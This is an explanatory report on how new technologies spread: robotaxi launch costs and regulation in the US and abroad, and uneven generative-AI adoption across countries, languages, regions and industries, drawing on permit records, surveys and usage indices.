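A company that wants its money back within five years needs at least C / (5m) cars, which is 200 cars at the higher cost and 10 at the lower one. How many places this adds depends on how many small towns there are. In many countries, the second-largest city has about half as many people as the largest, the third has about a third as many, and so on. Suppose the largest city could support 5,000 robotaxis and the others follow that rule:

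| Opening cost | Smallest fleet that repays in five years | Places worth opening | Cars in those places |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 200 | 25 | 19,100 |
| $10 million | 100 | 50 | 22,500 |
| $5 million | 50 | 100 | 25,900 |
| $1 million | 10 | 500 | 34,000 |

If the cost of opening a new place fell to a twentieth, twenty times as many places would be worth opening, but the number of cars would rise by only 78%. Robotaxi service could therefore spread to many new places suddenly while the national number of rides rises much less. Hundreds of towns would become worth opening at about the same time only if the cost fell in one step. If it fell by a tenth each year, they would become worth opening a few at a time over decades.

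The example makes small towns look more profitable than they would be, because it leaves out local costs that recur every year whatever the size of the fleet, such as depot rent and wages for the crew that rescues stuck cars. If these came to $500,000 a year, the town with 25 cars would have nothing left over and could never repay even $1 million. A company would have to run the service in such a town from a neighbouring city's depot, or hand the work to a local garage.

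Companies would also need the capacity to launch in that many towns. At Waymo's 2026 rate of about 12 openings a year, opening the 475 extra towns would take about 40 years. For them all to open close together, each launch would have to be quicker as well as cheaper, with far less local testing.

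## Do laws and public opposition change step by step or all at once?

A town gets no robotaxis if the law requires a person behind the wheel, even if the town is large enough for a service to recover the cost of opening there. New York and Washington, D.C. had such laws in December 2025, according to Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout*. About half the country permitted self-driving cars by then, and in some other states the law did not mention them.

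### Fifty sets of rules

States that permit driverless cars do so in different ways. Arizona applied its existing rules for ride-hailing companies, while California wrote new rules for robotaxis, according to the law review article *Regulating Robotaxis*.

Laws that neither explicitly permit nor prohibit a technology can leave its legality uncertain. Traffic codes, for example, often assume a human driver without requiring one. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2014 that automated vehicles were probably legal in the United States, but Waymo told Axios that it wanted "legal clarity" in Washington State, Minnesota and Illinois before deploying there. This uncertainty can deter a company with a lot to lose, even if a court might eventually rule in its favor.

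Neither New York nor Washington, D.C. has opened since. Washington officials were drafting a more favourable law at the end of 2025, and a Waymo spokesperson said the company would be ready in 2026. But Washington was not among Waymo's 15 cities that November.

Elsewhere, the law allowed driverless cars years before they were ready for public service. Colorado, Georgia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas passed laws in 2017 that let cars drive themselves with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's first public driverless rides came in 2025 in Austin and Atlanta, and in 2026 in Nashville and Denver. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had earlier run a short-lived service in Austin. The cars weren't good enough in 2017, so no overhang had built up and the laws had little immediate effect on service.

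### Seven permits in California

Two California agencies must give permission before a driverless car can carry paying passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The DMV has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means commercial use. The commission has four permits, one for each combination of rides with or without a safety driver and with or without a fare.

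Waymo took four years to collect the commission's approvals, from July 2019 to August 2023, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The California DMV (2021) announced Waymo's deployment permit on 30 September 2021, nearly two years before the company could charge for driverless rides.

A company that wants to serve a larger area has to go back to both agencies. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's applications to the commission:

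| Main area | Waymo applied | Commission approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Los Angeles | January 2024 | March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| San José | March 2025 | May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| San Diego, Sacramento and others | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6½ months |

The commissioners had to vote on the first application, but their staff can approve later ones because this only requires checking whether the company's passenger safety plan meets the commission's existing rules. The latest application took longer partly because the staff asked for more information about children riding alone and what happens to passengers when service breaks down.

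Local opposition had little effect on that decision. San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that local governments had no say. Its taxi committee objected too. The staff rejected both protests because the commission had already settled these questions, and told the objectors to raise them when the commission next revised its rules.

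Because the state makes the decision, a single approval covered 18 counties, where roughly four in five Californians live. If each county had to agree, covering the same area would have required 18 separate approvals, and some counties would probably have withheld theirs for years. The size of each legal step therefore depends a good deal on which level of government decides.

### A year after the map grew

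The DMV approved the larger area on 21 November 2025. Until then, Waymo could operate on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San José and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The new area included the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* lists the 18 counties, about 14 of which had no permitted area before.

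A year later, San Diego was the only city in the enlarged area that Waymo had added to its list. The service there began with 50 square miles and covered about 90 by 17 November 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026). Ninety square miles is just over a quarter of the city's land. Sacramento had no public service, although Waymo had announced plans for the city in February.

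This comparison overstates the delay after permission, because Waymo lacked full permission for most of that year. It waited about ten weeks before applying to the commission, which approved the application on 14 August 2026 (a week before the date Aere gives). According to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026), the first public rides were on 1 September, 18 days later. The gap was similar in Los Angeles in 2024, when Waymo began inviting the public about two weeks after the commission's approval.

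Service can follow permission within days if a company prepares locally while it waits. The same approval led to a jump in service in San Diego, where Waymo had spent the previous nine months driving, but no change in Sacramento, where it was not ready to open.

Waymo said in August that it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. Its permit covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice, according to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). But Waymo still has to check each new area, so the legal map shows only the outer limit of where it could offer service.

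Regulators can also require local preparation before granting permission. In 2025, the California DMV proposed a draft rule that would have required a company to drive 100,000 test miles in the part of California where it intended to operate before it could get a deployment permit. That would not delay a large company much, since 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the distance in 20 days.

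### Losing permission

Cruise had full permission in San Francisco for only 75 days. The commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides there on 10 August 2023. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. A California State Assembly paper notes that the suspension covered both Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

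Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every state. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The freeway ban of November 2026 was much narrower. The DMV restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left city streets open, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. The ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

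Waymo's nationwide pause on freeway rides affected only the five of its 13 operating areas where it had offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Cruise and Waymo both had good reason to extend a Californian decision to other states. A company's cars run much the same software everywhere, so a fault that a regulator finds near San Francisco probably exists in Phoenix too. States grant permission one at a time, but a company can lose that permission, or stop using it, in many states within days. Sudden falls in service may therefore be more likely than sudden rises to happen in many places at once.

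California's newer rules give officials smaller steps to take, so they have less need to suspend a whole fleet of driverless cars. Under regulations from April 2026, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to the cars, according to Sierra Daily News. The rules also tighten the safety criteria for permits and give the DMV more enforcement tools.

### Other countries

Several governments outside the United States changed their laws within about three years of each other:

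| Place | Date | Legal change |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | July 2021 | Cars may drive without a driver in approved areas |
| China | August 2022 | Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides with nobody else in the car |
| European Union | August 2022 | Common approval rules for fully automated vehicles, at first in small numbers |
| Japan | April 2023 | Local authorities may permit driverless services |
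| United Kingdom | May 2024 | Automated Vehicles Act, with the full system due in 2027 |

Service developed unevenly under these laws. Baidu built up large fleets in Chinese cities, while Japan's first services under its new law were small shuttles on fixed routes. In London, Wayve's cars still carried a licensed driver alongside passengers in September 2026, more than two years after the British Act.

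EU rules let a manufacturer get its vehicle approved once for all member states, but each state keeps its own traffic law and decides where the vehicle may drive, so one approval may not be enough to operate across the EU. In China, by contrast, cities run their own pilots under a national government that could stop them all.

American and European regulators also intervene at different times. *Regulating Robotaxis* explains that European authorities check vehicles before they go on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator relies mostly on investigations and recalls. The European system should therefore produce longer waits followed by larger steps, and the American one earlier starts and more reversals. Europe has too little driverless service to test this yet.

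### Do states copy each other?

In the worked example, copying could turn a smooth spread of approvals into a jump only if regulators gave each other's decisions a lot of weight. Political scientists have studied such copying among American states for more than fifty years.

Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) traced 88 policies, from highway departments to civil rights laws, and scored each state on how early it adopted them. Walker argued that states look to regional leaders for ideas. He also found that the time from first to last adoption fell from about 50 years in the late nineteenth century to about 25 by the middle of the twentieth. New York, Massachusetts and California ranked highest, but New York and Massachusetts are now among the states most reluctant to allow driverless taxis. A state's general readiness to try new policies is therefore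 a poor guide to how it will treat driverless taxis.

Later studies tried to separate copying from other causes. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry (1990) found that a state was more likely to start a lottery if its neighbours already had one. Its own finances and the timing of elections mattered too. Part of the neighbours' influence was presumably competition, since residents could cross the border to buy tickets. Robotaxis create less competition of that kind, because few people would travel to another state for a taxi.

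Charles Shipan and Craig Volden (2008) studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and responded to pressure from their state governments. The effect of imitation was short-lived, which suggests that approval in a famous city might lead a few others to copy it quickly without starting a long series of adoptions.

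Adoptions that come close together are not, by themselves, good evidence that states are copying each other. Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter showed in a formal model, also published in 2008, that states learning only from their own experience can produce many of the patterns that researchers attribute to diffusion. Five states passed driverless laws in 2017, exactly the number the worked example gives for its busiest year when every state decides independently. General Motors was also lobbying for similar bills in several states at about that time, which would have led those states to act at around the same time even if no legislator had looked at another state's law.

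Lawmakers have more evidence now than they did in 2017. Those in hesitant states can look at years of crash records from Arizona and California, as well as the Cruise suspension and the freeway ban. This evidence could speed up approval in some states and delay it in others.

### If Congress overrode the states

A federal law could replace dozens of separate state decisions with one. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, in September 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version. House members took up the idea again in 2026. State permits still determined where Waymo could operate in November that year, so no federal law had generally overridden state rules.

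The effect of an override would depend on what it covered. The 2017 bill would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction and performance of automated cars, but left them in charge of licensing, insurance and traffic law. New York's requirement that drivers keep a hand on the wheel is a traffic rule, so it might well have survived. The bill would also have eventually let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year without standard controls such as steering wheels, up from 2,500. That would have helped companies build purpose-made robotaxis, but it would not have allowed them to operate in any more states.

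A stronger law giving companies the right to operate everywhere would have a similar effect to ending the national ban in the worked example, but the overhang would be smaller because about half the country already allows them to operate.

The federal government can already reduce robotaxi service in every state at once through a recall, which regulators can use much more quickly than they can write a new rule. Waymo pulled nearly 4,000 robotaxis from freeways after a recall earlier in 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

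### Drivers, councils and voters

Opposition to driverless cars can delay them even where no law forbids them. Much of it comes from people who drive for a living, and better safety figures would not address their main complaint. In Minneapolis, several council members wanted a rule requiring a human driver in every car, and one of them, Jamal Osman, wrote that driverless fleets put jobs at risk and shift wealth out of the city. Axios reports that city leaders in Boston and Seattle also proposed bans. Waymo hired lobbyists in Minneapolis and, in September 2025, put a former head of policy at Uber in charge of its public policy.

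Whether city opposition matters depends on state law. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, and California's commission refused to give local governments a veto. Opponents in those states have to persuade a legislature, an agency or a court. In California, the Teamsters (2026), a union that represents many lorry drivers, sued the DMV over its April 2026 rules, which allow tests of heavy driverless lorries for the first time. The union argues that the DMV's process was so flawed that the rules must be struck down. If it wins, lorry companies could lose their new permission in one day.

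Public distrust may be easier to change than opposition over jobs. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one. People who have tried one tend to be less worried, but that may be partly because the keenest people try them first. In a field experiment that partly avoided this problem, Zhigang Xu and colleagues (2018) questioned about 300 students before and after a ride in an automated car and found that their trust rose. The students were young volunteers on a short ride, so the result may not apply to a wary public.

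If riding in driverless cars builds trust, people in cities with service will become more comfortable with them, while people elsewhere will stay nervous. The gap between states could then widen for a time, even if the same cars are available to all of them. But opposition could also grow with use, as more drivers lose income and more residents find a stalled car in their street. Copying models leave this out because they assume that each new adopter only makes the next one more willing.

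Local opposition can emerge in many places at once, as it did in the November 2026 votes on data centres. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted in ten states. Complaints about electricity bills, water and pollution were similar from place to place, and the decisions came at the same time because the measures shared an election day. Opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so these measures are not a fair sample of American opinion. The measures restrict the data centres that supply AI but leave residents free to use it.

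Opponents may achieve less as the industry grows. *Regulating Robotaxis* argues that governments can impose new rules fairly easily only for a short period, before the service has millions of users and a powerful lobby. Uber passed that point before many cities had acted. If so, a state that waits for robotaxis to prove themselves may have less control over them later.

### Why a regulator might open the door slowly

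Delay can also be a deliberate choice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove very harmful. Their answer rests on these assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster.
- The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually happens at a random time.
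- After a disaster, the new technology does more harm than good in every sector that uses it, and the harm grows with its power.
- Some sectors cannot switch back.
- Society becomes more confident with every year that passes without a disaster.

It is then best for a sector to adopt once

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g₁)]

- N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g₁ and g₀ are their growth rates.
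- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster.
- μ is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is.
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
- ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, which must be higher than both growth rates.

The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the risk that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by everything it would then lose. Sectors where the potential damage is small adopt first, and the others follow as μ falls.

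In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and there is a 20% chance that the new one is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Their formula gives these shares of sectors along the way:

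| Year | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier, because it soon offers larger gains, but finishes later, because the technology could do much more damage. Even careful adoption eventually becomes quite rapid. With the slower technology, no sector should switch for about 18 years, but half of all sectors switch between years 30 and 40.

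Acemoglu and Lensman add that private firms will usually adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. As one remedy, they consider banning it in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Like the national ban in the worked example, this could cause a jump in adoption when it ended.

The main objection is that people often learn about a technology's dangers by using it, while the model assumes that society learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. The assumption is plainly too strong for driverless cars. California learned how Waymo's cars behaved around freeway construction because the cars were driving there, and it would not have learned this by waiting another ten years. If learning depends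 on use, it makes more sense for a few places to start early while others watch, as the American states have roughly done without planning to.

The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology can never switch back. But the DMV ended Waymo's freeway driving in California in a day. If only 5% of sectors were unable to switch back, the same formula would give full adoption after about 15 years with the slower technology, instead of more than 40. The case for delay is therefore stronger for uses that are hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after finding that they harm learning.

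## How unevenly is AI used across countries and regions?

People have taken up generative AI unevenly across countries. In the second quarter of 2026, 73% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used it, compared with 13% in Thailand, according to Microsoft estimates reported by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). Permission and setup cannot be the only reasons for such differences, because a chatbot needs no depot, no local map and, in most countries, no permit.

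### Conversations per person

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index of where people use it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted a random sample of a million conversations from August 2025 by country and US state. They then calculated

index = share of all Claude conversations ÷ share of all people aged 15 to 64

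A country scores 1 if its share of Claude use matches its share of the working-age population. Israel scored highest, at 7, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Working-age Israelis therefore had about 35 times as many conversations per person as working-age Nigerians.

Richer countries use Claude more. A country with 1% more output per working-age person has about 0.7% more use per head, so one that is twice as rich has about 1.6 times the use per head. Among American states, 1% more output per working-age person goes with 1.8% more use per head, but income explains less than half of the variation. Washington, D.C. and Utah lead, well ahead of California. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences in use between states. Everyone in the United States can get the same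 Claude at the same price, so it makes sense that people's jobs would matter most there.

The kind of use also differs. Coding makes up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that people who had signed up a year before February 2026 devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. This difference fits the threshold model better than pure contagion, because the earliest users seem to have had the most to gain. But the data exclude people who tried Claude and gave up, and they may have been the casual users.

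### Counting people instead

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts from anonymised data on its own users and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The two measures rank countries very differently:

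| Country | Claude index, August 2025 | Share using any generative AI, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.00 | 36% |
| Singapore | 4.57 | 61% |
| South Korea | 3.73 | 31% |
| United States | 3.62 | 28% |
| United Kingdom | 2.67 | 39% |
| France | 1.94 | 44% |
| Germany | 1.84 | 29% |

Americans had nearly twice as many Claude conversations per head as the French, but Microsoft counted far fewer AI users per head in the United States than in France. The measures differ partly because Anthropic counts conversations, which gives heavy users more weight, while Microsoft counts each user once. Claude's users also have an unusual mix of occupations. In a survey of regular users for the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

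Anthropic's index also covers only Claude, and it measures relative use, so no country's index would change if everyone used Claude twice as much. India's share of Claude conversations fell from 7.2% in August 2025 to 5.8% in November, according to Anthropic's brief on India, but that doesn't mean Indians were using less AI. OpenAI had started selling a cheap version of ChatGPT there in August and gave it away free for a year from early November, which may have drawn some people away from Claude.

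Microsoft's figures conflict with survey results. Microsoft estimated use in the United States at 33% in the second quarter of 2026, but the survey in the Stanford summary found 62% in May. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed people in 2025 and found that use in the EU was highest in Denmark, at 48%, and nearly the lowest in Italy, at 20%. Microsoft put Denmark at 29% and Italy at 28%. Its estimates are probably more useful for tracking one country over time than for ranking countries.

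### Are the places behind catching up?

American states seemed at first to be evening out very quickly. Anthropic modelled the change over three months as

ln A(t) = β × ln A(t − 1)

where A is a state's index, t counts three-month periods and β is the fraction of the gap that remains after each one. Between August and November 2025, β was about 0.77. At that rate a state with an index of 2 would fall to 1.7 after three months and 1.1 after two years. For important technologies of the twentieth century, Anthropic takes β to be about 0.99, which means the same state would need 17 years just to get down to 1.4. Allowing for uncertainty, Anthropic estimated that states would reach equal use in two to five years.

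Three months later it revised the estimate to between five and nine years. Some slowing was likely, because random error makes places appear to converge. A small state that happens to have few conversations in one sample will usually have more in the next. Still, the top five states' share of use per head fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. Even nine years would be fast by historical standards.

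AI use did not become more even across countries. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 45% of population-adjusted use in the earlier data and 48% in February 2026.

Microsoft also reports a widening gap in AI use between what it calls the Global North and the Global South. In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the North and 13.1% in the South used generative AI. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

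The ratio of use in the North to use in the South hardly changed, going from 1.75 to 1.78. When two places follow the same S-curve a few years apart, the gap between them in percentage points grows until the leader has passed the halfway mark, so the widening gap doesn't show that the South has stalled. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's present level in four to five years. That is much shorter than the average lag of 45 years that Comin and Hobijn found for older technologies, though the estimate compares whole regions and assumes steady growth.

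Worldwide AI use has risen smoothly, from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 16.3% in the second half, then to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 18.8% in the second.

### What can stop someone using a website

Using AI requires, first of all, electricity and an internet connection. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. In the Global South, 89% of people have electricity (98% in the North), 66% use the internet (90% in the North) and 48% have basic digital skills (70% in the North).

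Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31% for the North and 23% for the South in early 2026. This shrinks the North's relative lead from 79% to 30%, which suggests that connectivity accounts for around half of the difference. But the calculation is partly circular, because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate how many people use AI.

Price matters less for trying AI than for using it regularly, because the main chatbots have free versions that limit how much people can do. A subscription of $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is 16% of income for someone who earns $1,500 a year. The coders and students who dominate use in poorer countries are the most likely to find that worth paying.

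OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to offer their products in Russia, Belarus, Iran or China, among other countries. Yet Microsoft lists Iran, Belarus and Russia among the fifteen economies where the share of people using AI grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026, by 31%, 28% and 25%. People there can reach American chatbots through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, or use Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek, which do not have this restriction. The American companies' restrictions therefore limit which AI people use more than whether they use AI at all.

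### Thousands of languages

Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models and datasets available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They used archived copies from each December between 2020 and 2025.

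English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom of the ranking gained about four. The number of models falls much more steeply after the 116th language, Maithili. Up to that point, a language ranked twice as far down as another has a little over half as many models, and after it, less than a third as many. Nearly all the languages ranked above Maithili have official status somewhere.

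Among languages that have any models, the number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million.

These counts measure developers' effort, and Occhini and colleagues say they are not a measure of quality. The counts don't measure use either. Most people use a few large commercial chatbots that are not on Hugging Face, and each of these handles dozens of languages. Many speakers of Nigerian Pidgin can also write to a chatbot in English. The study is good evidence that developers neglect most languages, but it doesn't show how many people go without AI as a result.

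Occhini and colleagues also estimated how many people speak a language that at least one ready-made conversational model covers. The curve for phones and computers starts slowly, but the fitted curve for language models starts at about 40% of its ceiling and reaches 78% a year later, because developers train a single model on hundreds of languages at once. The fit rests on only a few yearly figures, but the mechanism is plausible. It means one release can lower the language barrier in many countries on the same day.

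Use seems to grow more gradually than models' language skills improve. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's models scored 20 percentage points worse in Japanese than in English in March 2023 and 9 points worse in August 2024. On a harder test in August 2025, GPT-5's Japanese score was within 2 points of its English score. Microsoft's estimate of use in Japan rose from about 17% in the first half of 2025 to 24.7% a year later, so much of the growth came well after the biggest improvement. In South Korea, use rose by about 5 points in the half-year when GPT-5 came out with much better Korean, then by 6.4 points in early 2026 and 3.5 in the next quarter. Microsoft attributes the growth in both countries to models' better language skills, though it also mentions new government policies in Japan. Whatever the cause, use in both countries has grown faster for several quarters.

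### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training.

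In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's block as a natural experiment. Within days, Google searches for tools to get round the block and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose sharply above the level expected from trends in other countries. The economists also tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days, compared with other European countries, and then recovered.

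A fall of half seems too large to reflect ChatGPT's value, since it was only four months old and many programmers had yet to adopt it. Some of the lost time may have gone on setting up VPNs, and two days is a very short period. Their later paper, with more than 36,000 programmers, found instead that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. The evidence that people got round the block is stronger than the evidence that the block reduced output.

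Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023 is also weak evidence of what happens when a real barrier falls. Many of the keenest users never stopped, and four weeks was too short for much of an overhang to build up. Italy still has low AI use in Eurostat's survey, but the ban may not be the reason, because Italians were behind on digital skills long before 2023.

### DeepSeek's spring

China had a much larger change in early 2025, and no law had to change first. The government had allowed Chinese companies to offer chatbots to the public since August 2023. On 20 January 2025 the company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. Anyone could use it for free or download it and run it on their own machines.

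Announcements about DeepSeek's model came in quick succession. Tencent added it to WeChat, and carmakers and telephone companies said they were adopting it. In February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, presented 70 "digital employees" built on it. By the spring, more than 300 hospitals had deployed DeepSeek, according to a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* by Dian Zeng and colleagues, who worried that this was happening too fast. Hospitals could run the model inside their own networks without sending patients' records elsewhere, which removed one of the usual obstacles to AI in medicine.

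However, announcements are a poor measure of use. A hospital could say it had deployed DeepSeek once the model was running on a server, even if no doctors used it. Officials and managers also had good reason to be seen adopting a celebrated Chinese product.

Figures for the general public are more informative. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, gives these totals for users of generative AI:

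| Date | Users | Share of population | Rise in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 230 million | 16.4% | – |
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | 1.3 points |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 18.8 points |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 6.3 points |

The rise in the first half of 2025 equals about seven years of growth at the previous rate, or four to five years if the earlier growth was exponential. This is the clearest national jump in AI use so far, but the baseline is only two surveys, and part of the rise may have come from apps that people already had, such as WeChat, adding AI features. Microsoft's data show a much lower level of use. China is missing from its top 25 for the second half of 2025, where the lowest figure is 27.8%, but an American company's data may well undercount people who use Chinese phone apps.

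The research firm QuestMobile estimated that DeepSeek's app fell from 194 million monthly users in March 2025 to 143 million in August, by which time ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had overtaken it. The total number of users kept growing as people moved between products. In the contagion model, DeepSeek's fame looks like a sudden outside influence that brought in people who then kept using AI, though not necessarily DeepSeek.

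### Waiting for the European version

AI companies have often released products later in the European Union than in the United States:

| Product | First public release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
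| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

No regulator had banned these products. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received enough information, and Meta paused its plans when the same authority objected to training on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to work with competitors' products.

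The delays have not left Europeans behind in overall AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that use grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the South during late 2025, and several EU countries were near the front. Use in France had reached 49.6% by the second quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest in the world (Rakt, 2026, *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA*). This is probably because ChatGPT opened in the EU on the same day as in the United States, so people who could not get Claude or Bard already had something similar.

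Companies rarely publish weekly use by country, so it is hard to see what happened straight after each release. Data on Claude allow a partial check. Fifteen months after Claude reached the EU, people in France and Germany were using it nearly twice as much as their populations would suggest, but only about half as much per head as Americans. Britain, which got the website ten months before the EU, was in between. This order is consistent with a late start having a lasting effect, but Britons may also use Claude more because they speak English, and Japan, which got Claude in 2023, was level with Germany.

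## Why do some sectors adopt AI years before others?

American firms can mostly buy the same AI products at the same prices, yet some industries use them far more than others. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 25% of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Retail is near the low end, with about 14% of retailers using AI in May 2026, compared with just under 20% of businesses nationally and 34% in finance and insurance (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

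### What the adoption figures count

The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks, so a café owner who had a chatbot write one advert counts as a user. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. In the last survey with the old wording, 10% of businesses reported using AI, and in surveys over the next few months, 17% or more did. Joining the two series would make about two years of growth appear to happen in a few weeks, all of it because of the new wording. With the new wording, use has risen by about 7 percentage points in a year, with no obvious jump.

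*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Most of these firms used AI in limited ways: 57% applied it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist workers with their tasks. Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how deeply large listed companies use AI. They collected the passages about AI in the annual reports of 510 companies and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and 10% scored 4, the score for companies that use AI in production and expect financial results from it. In 2022, 5% scored 4 or 5. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of those with the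 top score.

| Industry, 2025 | No use, or only exploring | In some products or processes | In production or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| Health care equipment and services | 17% | 51% | 31% |
| Retailing | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| Banks | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| Utilities | 61% | 35% | 3% |

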